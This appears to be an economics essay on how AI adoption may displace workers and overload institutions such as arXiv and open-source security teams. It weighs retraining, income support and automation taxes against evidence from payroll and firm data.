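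A more serious objection is to the 35% automated share. If AI takes over a third of the tasks in every job, employers might redesign jobs and keep most of their staff. New kinds of work could also appear, as secretarial jobs did in industries that had not employed secretaries before. In the model, automation does not directly increase demand for workers elsewhere. Lowering the automated share to 25% almost halves the welfare threshold, to 3.8%.

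Retirement could also absorb part of the change. With a working life of about 50 years, roughly 2% of the workforce retires each year. If those retirements happened in the occupations losing jobs, and employers left the posts unfilled, retirement could cover most of the peak displacement on the slower path but less than a quarter of it on the faster one. Young people who would have taken those posts would have to look elsewhere.

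The model also leaves out how AI changes prices, incomes and spending across the economy. Cheaper services might leave customers with more money to spend on other things, which would create jobs. Or displaced workers might cut their spending and put other people out of work. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little confidence. The basic mechanism is more convincing because it only requires that displacement can grow faster than the number of suitable openings.

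### How long the losses last

Evidence from past layoffs suggests that timing matters. Most of the millions of layoffs in an ordinary year do little lasting harm, but losing a long-held job often does. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used US Social Security records to compare the earnings of men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with those of similar men who kept theirs. The men who lost their jobs were 50 or younger and had spent at least three years with their employer.

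| | Displaced in an expansion | Displaced in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings loss in the first year | 25% | 39% |
| Earnings loss 10 to 20 years later | About 10% | 15% to 20% |

Over 20 years, laid-off workers lost a total worth 1.4 years of their previous earnings if the national unemployment rate was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. The comparison group may overstate the losses somewhat, because it includes only men who stayed with their employer for the next few years. That is less likely to explain why losses were twice as large when unemployment was high.

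Levy Yeyati's model leaves out the skills and seniority that workers lose with a particular job, on the grounds that the same number of people lose them however fast they are displaced. But if each person loses more when many people are looking for work, the model understates the harm from rapid displacement. In a recession, employers also hire less because their sales have fallen. AI could displace many people while sales are growing, in which case the losses might be smaller than those in past recessions.

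Technological change seems to make job loss more costly for workers. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to it. New jobs in a worker's old occupation require new skills, and workers who lack them move to occupations that use the skills they have. A Goldman Sachs study of four decades of data, reported by Fortune (2026), found a smaller effect. Workers displaced from occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their loss of pay on returning was just over 3% larger. Those displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 also accumulated less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

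Some countries seem to reabsorb displaced workers much better than others. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) found that earnings losses after layoffs were three times as high in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden. According to the Finnish research institute VATT, about 20% of laid-off workers in the southern countries had not found a job five years later, compared with 5% in the Nordic ones. VATT links smaller losses to active labour market policies, such as training and help with finding work, but the countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that these policies caused the difference.

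Some workers will find adjustment much harder than others. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimate that 6.1 million US workers, 4.2% of those they studied, are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Most are in clerical and administrative jobs. If firms automated those jobs first, a backlog of unemployed workers could build up even while displacement across the economy was modest.

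### Workers who cannot borrow

A displaced worker may expect to earn a reasonable wage again in a few years but have trouble paying the rent until then. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that when such workers can't borrow, firms can automate too fast, even from the standpoint of a government that doesn't care about inequality. A worker who can't borrow might prefer $1,000 today to $1,500 in five years. At an interest rate of 2%, a firm values $1,000 today the same as about $1,100 in five years. The firm therefore automates without allowing for how much workers need income in the first few years.

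Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. They found that the best policy would slow automation so that it took 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. The policy would tax investment in automation at about 5% at first, rising to about 7% over a decade and falling to zero by around year 25. Workers in automated occupations would gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19% and new generations 0.08%. The overall gain would be only 0.20%, which is small for a policy that delays the halfway point by six years.

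Slowing automation might help more in the case of AI. In Beraja and Zorzi's numerical experiments, it helped more when wages in the two kinds of occupation diverged faster than they had in the past. Their result doesn't depend on a limit on retraining places, so it gives separate support to Levy Yeyati's conclusion. But both models start from the assumption that automation displaces workers and lowers pay in the jobs it affects, so neither would apply to AI that mainly helps people do their existing jobs.

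### More retraining and better income support

The simplest remedy in Levy Yeyati's model is more capacity. Doubling it would cut the cost that one more displaced worker imposes on the rest of the queue from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. Formal retraining would have to grow enormously to double capacity on its own. The main US programme, set up under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, less than 1% of the number who would lose work in the slower path's peak year.

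In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied 1.9 million periods of training under the programme, comparing trainees with similar people who had received only help with their job search. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, the benefit of training rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–24, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations.

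This is encouraging, but people who choose training may be more determined than those who don't, even if they look alike in the records, and that would inflate the measured benefit. The measured benefit would also rise if AI were lowering the earnings of people who didn't train. In that case, training would protect workers from a loss without making them better off than before.

A Google DeepMind paper, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), is less encouraging. It analysed over 23 million records from the same programme and found that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field, and some of the wage gains may have been recovery from an unusually bad period. The two studies measure exposure differently, one by what AI can do and the other by how routine the work is, so both could be right. Neither study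 assigned people to training at random.

In a 2013 randomised study, Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that helping some job seekers could come partly at the expense of those who received no help, because they were competing for the same jobs. A retraining programme could have the same problem on a larger scale. More courses will shorten the queue if the bottleneck is a shortage of instructors, but if it is a shortage of vacancies, they may mostly change who gets hired first. Training in occupations that are short of workers should therefore do more good than training in general job-search skills.

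Income support would help people who can't borrow, and can also keep them in the labour force. Levy Yeyati cites US evidence that ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits cut the share of long-term unemployed people leaving the labour force each month from 9.3% to about 8.8%. Other research found that the benefits had little effect on how fast people got jobs. But in a crowded system, people who stay make the queue longer. Disability benefits and early retirement shorten it, but may mean that people never work again. Neither choice is always better. A 63-year-old, for example, may gain little from two years of retraining.

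Compensating workers with money alone instead of slowing automation would be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefit of their automation tax would take wage supplements worth about $19,000 for the average affected worker. The total would be about $1.1 trillion, around 40 times the long-run value of the US budget for a similar programme for workers hurt by trade. Most of that money would be transferred between people, so the loss to the economy would be smaller. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), which looks for ways to redistribute income without limiting adoption, notes that AI's productivity determines both how much workers lose and how much income a government can tax to compensate them.

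### Faster or slower adoption

OpenAI wants countries to close the overhang by adopting AI faster. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) forecasts double-digit GDP growth, affordable health care and rapid scientific progress, which would justify considerable disruption. In its proposals for Europe, OpenAI (2026) cites a European Investment Bank finding that AI has already raised labour productivity there by about 4%. This figure isn't comparable with Levy Yeyati's 7.2% threshold, which refers to future gains.

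OpenAI's programme for governments also includes AI training and certifications, as Osborne describes. These may help displaced workers find jobs, but they also help employers adopt AI sooner, which could displace more workers. The effect on the queue depends on whether displacement or the capacity to reabsorb workers grows faster.

The opposite policy is to slow adoption with a temporary tax. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) studied the automation of routine jobs and competition from Chinese imports, and in both cases favoured temporary taxes that peak at up to 10%. They estimate that only 2.7% of workers in routine jobs move to unaffected work each year. This is far more pessimistic than Levy Yeyati's rate of 1.26, which measures how fast people finish training once they have started, not how fast they leave a declining occupation. If displaced office workers move at closer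 to the slower rate, Levy Yeyati's model is too optimistic about both paths.

Lehr and Restrepo nevertheless found no gain from slowing technological progress. A small tax on using a technology discourages only the uses that were barely worthwhile, so society loses little, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower progress, by contrast, also holds back the most valuable uses and raises no revenue. Their results therefore support managing how firms use AI more than they support holding back the models.

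*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes a stronger case for a tax. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but when the worker then spends less, other firms lose nearly all of the resulting sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group. In the paper's model, a tax on automation removes this incentive, but retraining and a universal basic income don't. The argument applies only if displaced workers aren't reabsorbed quickly enough, and it weakens if the firms' owners spend or invest the money saved.

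A tax on AI would also be hard to design. The same subscription can help one employee work better and replace another, and a firm can buy it from abroad. As alternatives, Beraja and Zorzi suggest severance pay or higher payroll taxes after layoffs caused by automation. These would discourage displacement but not other uses of AI, although employers would have a reason to misreport the cause of layoffs. Measures in one country may also fail to protect its workers if their employers lose customers to foreign competitors that use more AI, much as American furniture makers lost customers to Chinese ones.

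Delay could even make peak job losses worse. Suppose a government holds adoption at 10% for five years, and firms then adopt at Levy Yeyati's faster speed. They reach the halfway point after 7.2 years, almost exactly when they would have on the slower path with no delay. But in the peak year 8.8% of the workforce loses work instead of 2.6%. If AI could by then take over 45% of work instead of 35%, the peak would be 11.3%.

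Better models, lower prices and tools already tested elsewhere would give firms good reasons to adopt AI quickly after a delay, though they wouldn't necessarily do so. The capacity to reabsorb displaced workers would have to grow by about 27% a year during a five-year delay to keep peak displacement, relative to that capacity, no higher than on the slower path. At the 5% annual growth that Levy Yeyati considers, capacity would grow by only 28% in total.

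The case for a delay is therefore weak if a government only postpones adoption, and stronger if it uses the time to expand training for jobs with vacancies and improve income support while firms adopt AI gradually. If capacity were twice Levy Yeyati's reference level, even the OECD's lower estimate of the productivity gain would justify the faster path on welfare grounds.

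## What jobs and productivity data show so far

Levy Yeyati's faster path starts when AI has already taken over a tenth of the work it will eventually do. In an economy the size of the United States, about 420,000 people a month would already be losing work at that point, rising to almost 1.2 million a month at the peak. Official figures don't show job losses on anything like this scale. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 and that employers cut just 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, but the monthly survey is too imprecise to distinguish a loss of 6,000 from no change.

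The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it fell as people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Rainey quotes one economist who called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that hardly anyone was left to hire. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research was more measured, noting in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which is enough to keep unemployment from rising when there is almost no net immigration. But the unemployment rate also leaves out displaced workers who give up looking, as many do in Levy Yeyati's model. To detect an effect of AI, researchers have to compare people whose work is more exposed to it with people whose work is less exposed.

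### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by β, the feasibility score that Anthropic also used, and compares people of the same age across the groups.

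Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it rose by about 10%. Exposed employment therefore stood 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find no widespread displacement.

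The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people rather than letting more go. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Base pay hardly diverged, but it excludes bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid office jobs. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and didn't show the same decline where people mostly work alongside it.

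A 19% gap is large for the workers affected but small for the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-percentage-point difference for those workers comes to about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample, or a quarter of a percent a year. By comparison, even Levy Yeyati's slower path displaces about 0.9% of the workforce a year at its start.

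The gap is still growing, but not faster than before. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026). The gap reached 15% by July 2025, after 32 months, and 19% after another 11. That is about 0.47 points a month at first and 0.36 more recently, though the percentages are rounded, so the pace may not have changed. If AI is responsible, this is evidence of gradual change.

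### Other explanations for the gap

Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that AI came too late to have started the decline. They found that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had occurred by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT with the security guarantees that large companies wanted.

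They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. A year later it has no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter, while the older groups are the same size because people aging into them have replaced those aging out. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations did fall roughly in parallel.

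The timing argument is convincing for the first year or so. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the study monthly in its *Canaries dashboard*, accepts that the early declines probably had other causes. With the broadest controls, the decline in AI-exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The ageing argument explains why a hiring slump hits the young, but not why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start younger.

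Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the later widening of the gap, because it continued after rates had stabilised and then fallen. The end of the pandemic hiring boom is also a weaker explanation, because the decline continued after the earlier gains had disappeared. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, but had returned to its earlier level by November 2022. It then fell to about 17 points below that level.

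Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. These figures cover workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018, and compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
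| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The 8-point gap could be due to chance. The measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from older data and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software or finance. Allowing for education makes the largest difference, but the reason is unclear. The pandemic may have left graduates less prepared, which would have nothing to do with AI. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

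Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that remote work is the main cause of the decline in junior hiring. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains and that of AI mostly disappears. This is plausible because beginners learn less from colleagues who aren't in the room. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the ADP payroll records and still found an effect of AI exposure, so the result depends on the dataset.

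The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two estimates are close in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ more in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. A real decline in entry-level office work therefore seems likely, but applying the 19% figure to all young Americans in exposed jobs would exaggerate it.

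### Employers that adopted AI

Exposure scores measure what AI could do, so a better test of its effects is to compare employers who use it with employers who don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, programmers, office clerks and teachers. It linked their answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

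The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the March 2026 version of the paper rules out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day or whose employers provided training. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that AI caused the decline, in which a firm buys AI and stops hiring junior workers.

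Chatbot users' work had changed. Where employers promoted the tools, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect average earnings.

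These results support gradual change up to the end of 2024, but we can learn little from them about agents, which were barely in use by then. If the length of tasks that AI can perform has kept doubling every seven months, it has grown about elevenfold since the Danish records ended. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any effect common to both. If a translation agency's customers start using a chatbot themselves, the agency loses work whether or not it has adopted AI.

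Research on earlier AI helps explain why the totals move so little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) used CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify what each firm used AI for and which tasks that affected. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, so the study relied on the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made adoption cheaper for them.

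A one standard deviation increase in the average exposure of a job's tasks to AI reduced that job's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A similar increase in how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5%. When AI handles only a few tasks, such as filing expense reports, workers can spend more time on the rest of their job. They have less other work to move to when AI can do a little of everything, as with a customer service chatbot. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more. Overall, even the worst-affected groups, in business, finance and engineering, lost less than 2% of their share of employment in five years.

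This is evidence of gradual change, but it comes from AI that did narrow tasks. An agent that could do most of a job would raise average exposure and leave the worker little else to do, which would weaken one of the two forces that offset the losses.

Firms that spend heavily on generative AI have so far added staff. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched payments handled by the finance company Ramp with workforce records from Revelio Labs for 21,559 US firms. The heaviest spenders increased their staff by about 10% after adopting AI, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Light spenders saw no significant change. ThePrint's *Companies that invested heavily in AI hired more people* describes the added staff as white-collar.

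"Heavy" is relative here. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that these firms spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months, or about $400 a year. The Atlanta Fed (2026) puts average AI spending by US firms this year at roughly $2,000 per employee, though it may count more kinds of spending. Many of the adopters were also fast-growing, venture-backed companies, as WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026) notes, and such companies hire a lot of people with or without AI.

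Employment can grow at firms that adopt AI while falling overall. If an adopter grows from 100 staff to 110 by taking customers from a rival that shrinks from 100 to 85, the study records 10% growth while the industry loses 5 jobs. The results therefore don't show whether total employment will change gradually or suddenly, but they are decent evidence that buying AI doesn't usually lead a firm to cut its own staff within two years.

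In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, more than 90% of executives said that AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to reduce employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three. US executives expected a larger cut of 1.2%, or about 0.4% a year, while a sample of US employees expected an increase of 0.5%. US finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze, McClure and colleagues likewise expected a cut of less than 0.4% in 2026, with large firms shrinking and small ones growing. These forecasts all describe gradual change, but they leave out firms that don't exist yet, and executives can't foresee models that haven't been released.

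### Call centres and freelance work

Customer service is a useful test because chatbots can do much of the work and firms have strong reasons to try them. The ADP data on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, last updated in October 2026, again show young workers faring worse, with employment of customer service representatives falling noticeably among people aged 22 to 30 and growing among older workers. The occupation is losing its entry-level jobs first, as telephone operating did in the 1930s.

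Moving work abroad could produce the same pattern without AI. If a company stopped hiring for its call centre in Ohio and hired in the Philippines instead, its American staff would shrink first in the youngest age group, just as if a chatbot had taken the entry-level work. Worldwide employment would be a better measure of AI's effect, because moving a job between countries doesn't change the total.

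A modest decline would also require few layoffs. If a call centre needed 2% fewer people each year and 10% of its staff left anyway, it could shrink by leaving one vacancy in five unfilled. So far the ADP data are evidence of gradual change in customer service, since employment of older workers is still growing.

Freelance writing and translation changed much faster. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that demand for such work on online platforms fell by 20% to 50% after generative AI arrived, while demand for AI-related work grew. A client who hires freelancers one job at a time can switch to a chatbot without dismissing anyone or reorganising a department. This is the best evidence so far that AI can cause sudden losses, but it comes from a small part of the labour market with almost none of the obstacles that slow adoption in ordinary firms.

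### How much AI has raised productivity

Experiments show large productivity gains on single tasks. In the studies reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, people worked 20% to 60% more productively with AI in controlled trials and 15% to 30% more in field experiments. Over 70% of the studies used simple, well-defined tasks. Yet 89% of executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on sales per employee.

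These findings are compatible. Someone who uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, as the executives did on average, and gets 25% more done in that time gains about 1% over the week. A gain that small would be hard to find in a company's accounts, particularly if the person spends the saved time on something that doesn't add to sales.

Economists disagree more about what comes next. Many start from a rule known as Hulten's theorem, which says roughly that

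economy-wide gain = share of costs affected × average saving on them

If AI saves 20% on work that makes up 5% of costs, the whole economy gains 1%. If the same saving applies to 40% of costs, it gains 8%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much work AI will affect and how soon. Yotzov and colleagues list several estimates, which imply very different yearly gains.

| Estimate | Total gain | Average per year |
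|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, US | At most 0.66% over ten years | 0.07% |
| Florian Misch and colleagues, Europe | 1.1% over five years | 0.2% |
| Executives in four countries | 1.4% over three years | 0.5% |
| US executives | 2.25% over three years | 0.7% |
| Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, US | About 16% over ten years | 1.5% |

The estimates by Acemoglu and by Misch and colleagues are for output per unit of labour and capital combined, and the others are for output per worker, which usually grows faster. The choice of measure explains only a small part of the twentyfold difference.

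National productivity statistics can't settle the dispute quickly. Brynjolfsson believes the economy is "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase", as the J-curve would predict. A rise in measured productivity would fit that view, but it could have other causes. If a million of 160 million workers stopped working, and they had produced half as much as the average, output per worker would rise by about 0.3% although nobody had become more productive. That is almost half the productivity gain US executives expect from AI in a year. Firms might also get more out of existing staff simply because they are reluctant to hire.

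The Atlanta Fed's figure of $2,000 in AI spending per employee comes to $280 billion this year, or just under 1% of US output. Some of that spending is an investment in later years, but if AI doesn't eventually raise productivity by at least 1%, firms will have spent more than they gained. A slow start doesn't rule out a large gain later, so productivity figures aren't yet evidence for either gradual or sudden change.

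### Signs of an abrupt change

Steady employment is weak evidence against a sudden change later. Suppose a human-run firm can do a piece of work for $100, an AI-run firm can do it for $160, and AI's cost falls by 10% a year. After four years AI still costs $105, and customers have no reason to switch. A year later it costs $94, less than the human-run firm. Until then, employment looks the same as it would if AI's cost had never fallen. AI's progress would show up in costs and in tests of whole projects long before it showed up in jobs. On one such test, the Remote Labor Index, the best score has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%.

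Even so, some labour-market data should change early in an abrupt shift.

| Indicator | Gradual change | Abrupt change | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs in exposed jobs | Spread over the year | Bunched in a few months, while sales hold up | Young workers left jobs less often than in 2022 |
| Ages affected | Mostly new entrants | Experienced workers too | Clear to age 25, slight to 34 |
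| Gap for young workers | Widens steadily | Widens faster and faster | Four points in the latest 11 months |
| Pay of existing staff | Roughly keeps pace | Falls behind before jobs disappear | Slightly slower growth in exposed jobs |
| Firm closures | Similar across industries | A wave in exposed industries | Poorly covered |

If the model by Imas and colleagues is right, pay would fall first, because workers in the model lose about 11% of their pay before AI-run firms take their jobs. The difference in the ADP data is far smaller than that, though employers often avoid cutting pay even when they would like to.

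Layoff announcements are a poor substitute for data on when and where people lose jobs. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that a smaller team with AI tools could do more. The Irish Times (2026) notes that companies would rather credit AI than admit to weak results or a change of plan. The same article reports that Meta's January cuts fell on its virtual-reality business. Unemployment claims are harder for companies to misrepresent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed college graduates. These claims would be worth tracking monthly.

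The timing of job losses matters as well as the total. If an occupation lost half or more of a year's losses in three months, rather than the quarter expected at an even pace, while customers were buying as much as before, a recession would be an unlikely cause. On Levy Yeyati's faster path, peak displacement would add almost 1.2 million job losses a month to an ordinary total of well over a million, which would be hard to miss. The slower path's 350,000 a month would be easy to mistake for a mild downturn. If employers stopped replacing workers who left, they would not add to layoffs at all, and hiring rates for experienced workers would be the better measure.

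The largest gap in the data is closures of whole firms. The main ADP sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, and executive surveys reach only firms that still exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included firms that opened or closed, so the omission has probably not distorted the findings yet. But if AI-run competitors began to bankrupt translation agencies or outsourced call centres, the main sample would leave out the firms that suffered most. A quarterly count of closures in exposed industries, weighted by employment, would fill that gap. Tracking the share of each industry's sales that goes to new firms with very few staff would also help, because older firms would lose customers to them before failing.

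## Institutions that receive more than they can process

AI can cause abrupt disruption even where nobody loses a job. People who submit research papers, appeals or bug reports can start using AI in an afternoon, but the offices that check what they send may need years to hire staff or change procedures.

### How a backlog builds up

Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a day and usually receives 95. If arrivals rise to 110, its backlog grows by 10 cases a day. The backlog outlasts the surge, because once arrivals return to 95 the office can clear only five old cases a day.

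| Cases arriving per day | Backlog after a year (250 working days) | Time to clear it once arrivals return to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | None | None |
| 101 | 250 | 50 working days |
| 110 | 2,500 | 2 years |
| 133 | 8,250 | 6.6 years |

Smooth growth in cases is enough to push an office over its limit. Suppose an office can process 100 cases a day. If arrivals start at 95 a day and grow by 40% a year, they pass that limit after about eight weeks, and by the end of the year about 3,300 cases are waiting. Waiting times would not rise during the first eight weeks, so managers who relied on them would have no warning of the backlog.

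AI can overload an office without adding any cases, by making submissions longer or harder to check. An office that can process 100 submissions a day can keep up with 95, but if each takes 10% more time, it can process only about 91 and a backlog grows. Displaced workers waiting for retraining form a similar queue, but each joins it once, whereas one person with an AI agent can submit dozens of reports a week.

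### Research papers

Scientists post papers on arXiv, the largest preprint server, before journals have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

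On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, most people submitted far too few papers to strain the moderators, because each one took so long to write.

The limit followed several other restrictions. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv had stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science about a year earlier. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Submissions kept growing despite these measures. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts October's total at a record 42,152, up 4% in a month,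 compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years.

One month is too short to judge the limit, and total submissions may be the wrong measure. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If the limit stops those authors, moderators could have less work even while total submissions rise. Moderators' hours, or the number of days a good paper waits, would be a better measure. Dietterich said that good papers could be delayed for days or weeks, which is inconvenient but does not amount to a breakdown.

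The limit is also easy to get around. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects more fundamentally that the pace at which science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers have. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory might honestly produce more than two papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit too. But without a limit, volunteers' time would still be scarce, and the people who submitted most would take up most of it.

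### Software flaws

Software developers face a larger surge. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) published that year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with another count, which stood at 97,664 a day later and at 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with AI's help, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

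The best before-and-after figures for a single team come from curl, a free program for transferring data that many other programs rely on. In September 2025, its security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Assessing them took from hours to several days. About 13 months later, the team was receiving ten reports a day, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That week was exceptional, but the rate was about 20 times the earlier one. If an average report took one person only four hours, ten a day would occupy five people full time.

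Better AI has made the overload harder to manage. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The people who maintain open-source projects used to receive mostly worthless AI reports and now receive many good ones. They can close a worthless report quickly, but a real flaw needs a fix, a test and an announcement. Stenberg, who leads curl, considered dismissing all minor flaws but decided against it because someone else could then register them officially, and the work would come back.

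Anthropic's own figures show the same problem across hundreds of projects. Since April 2026, its Project Glasswing has used its models to search important software for flaws, and the company keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a VulnCheck analysis that found 217 flaws in the ledger marked "fixed" and another 4,866 reported to maintainers.

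The count of 217 is too low. According to Anthropic (2026), maintainers have repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported by 2 November. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 includes every fix maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be harsh about a rival source.

The backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing, even by Anthropic's count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May, of which 97 had been repaired. Over the next 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more, while maintainers repaired about 530. The share repaired rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still open tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the open reports, even if no more arrived.

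Some of those reports will never require a fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. A duplicate wastes a maintainer's time, but it also means someone else had already found the flaw and perhaps fixed it.

### Evidence that repair can keep up

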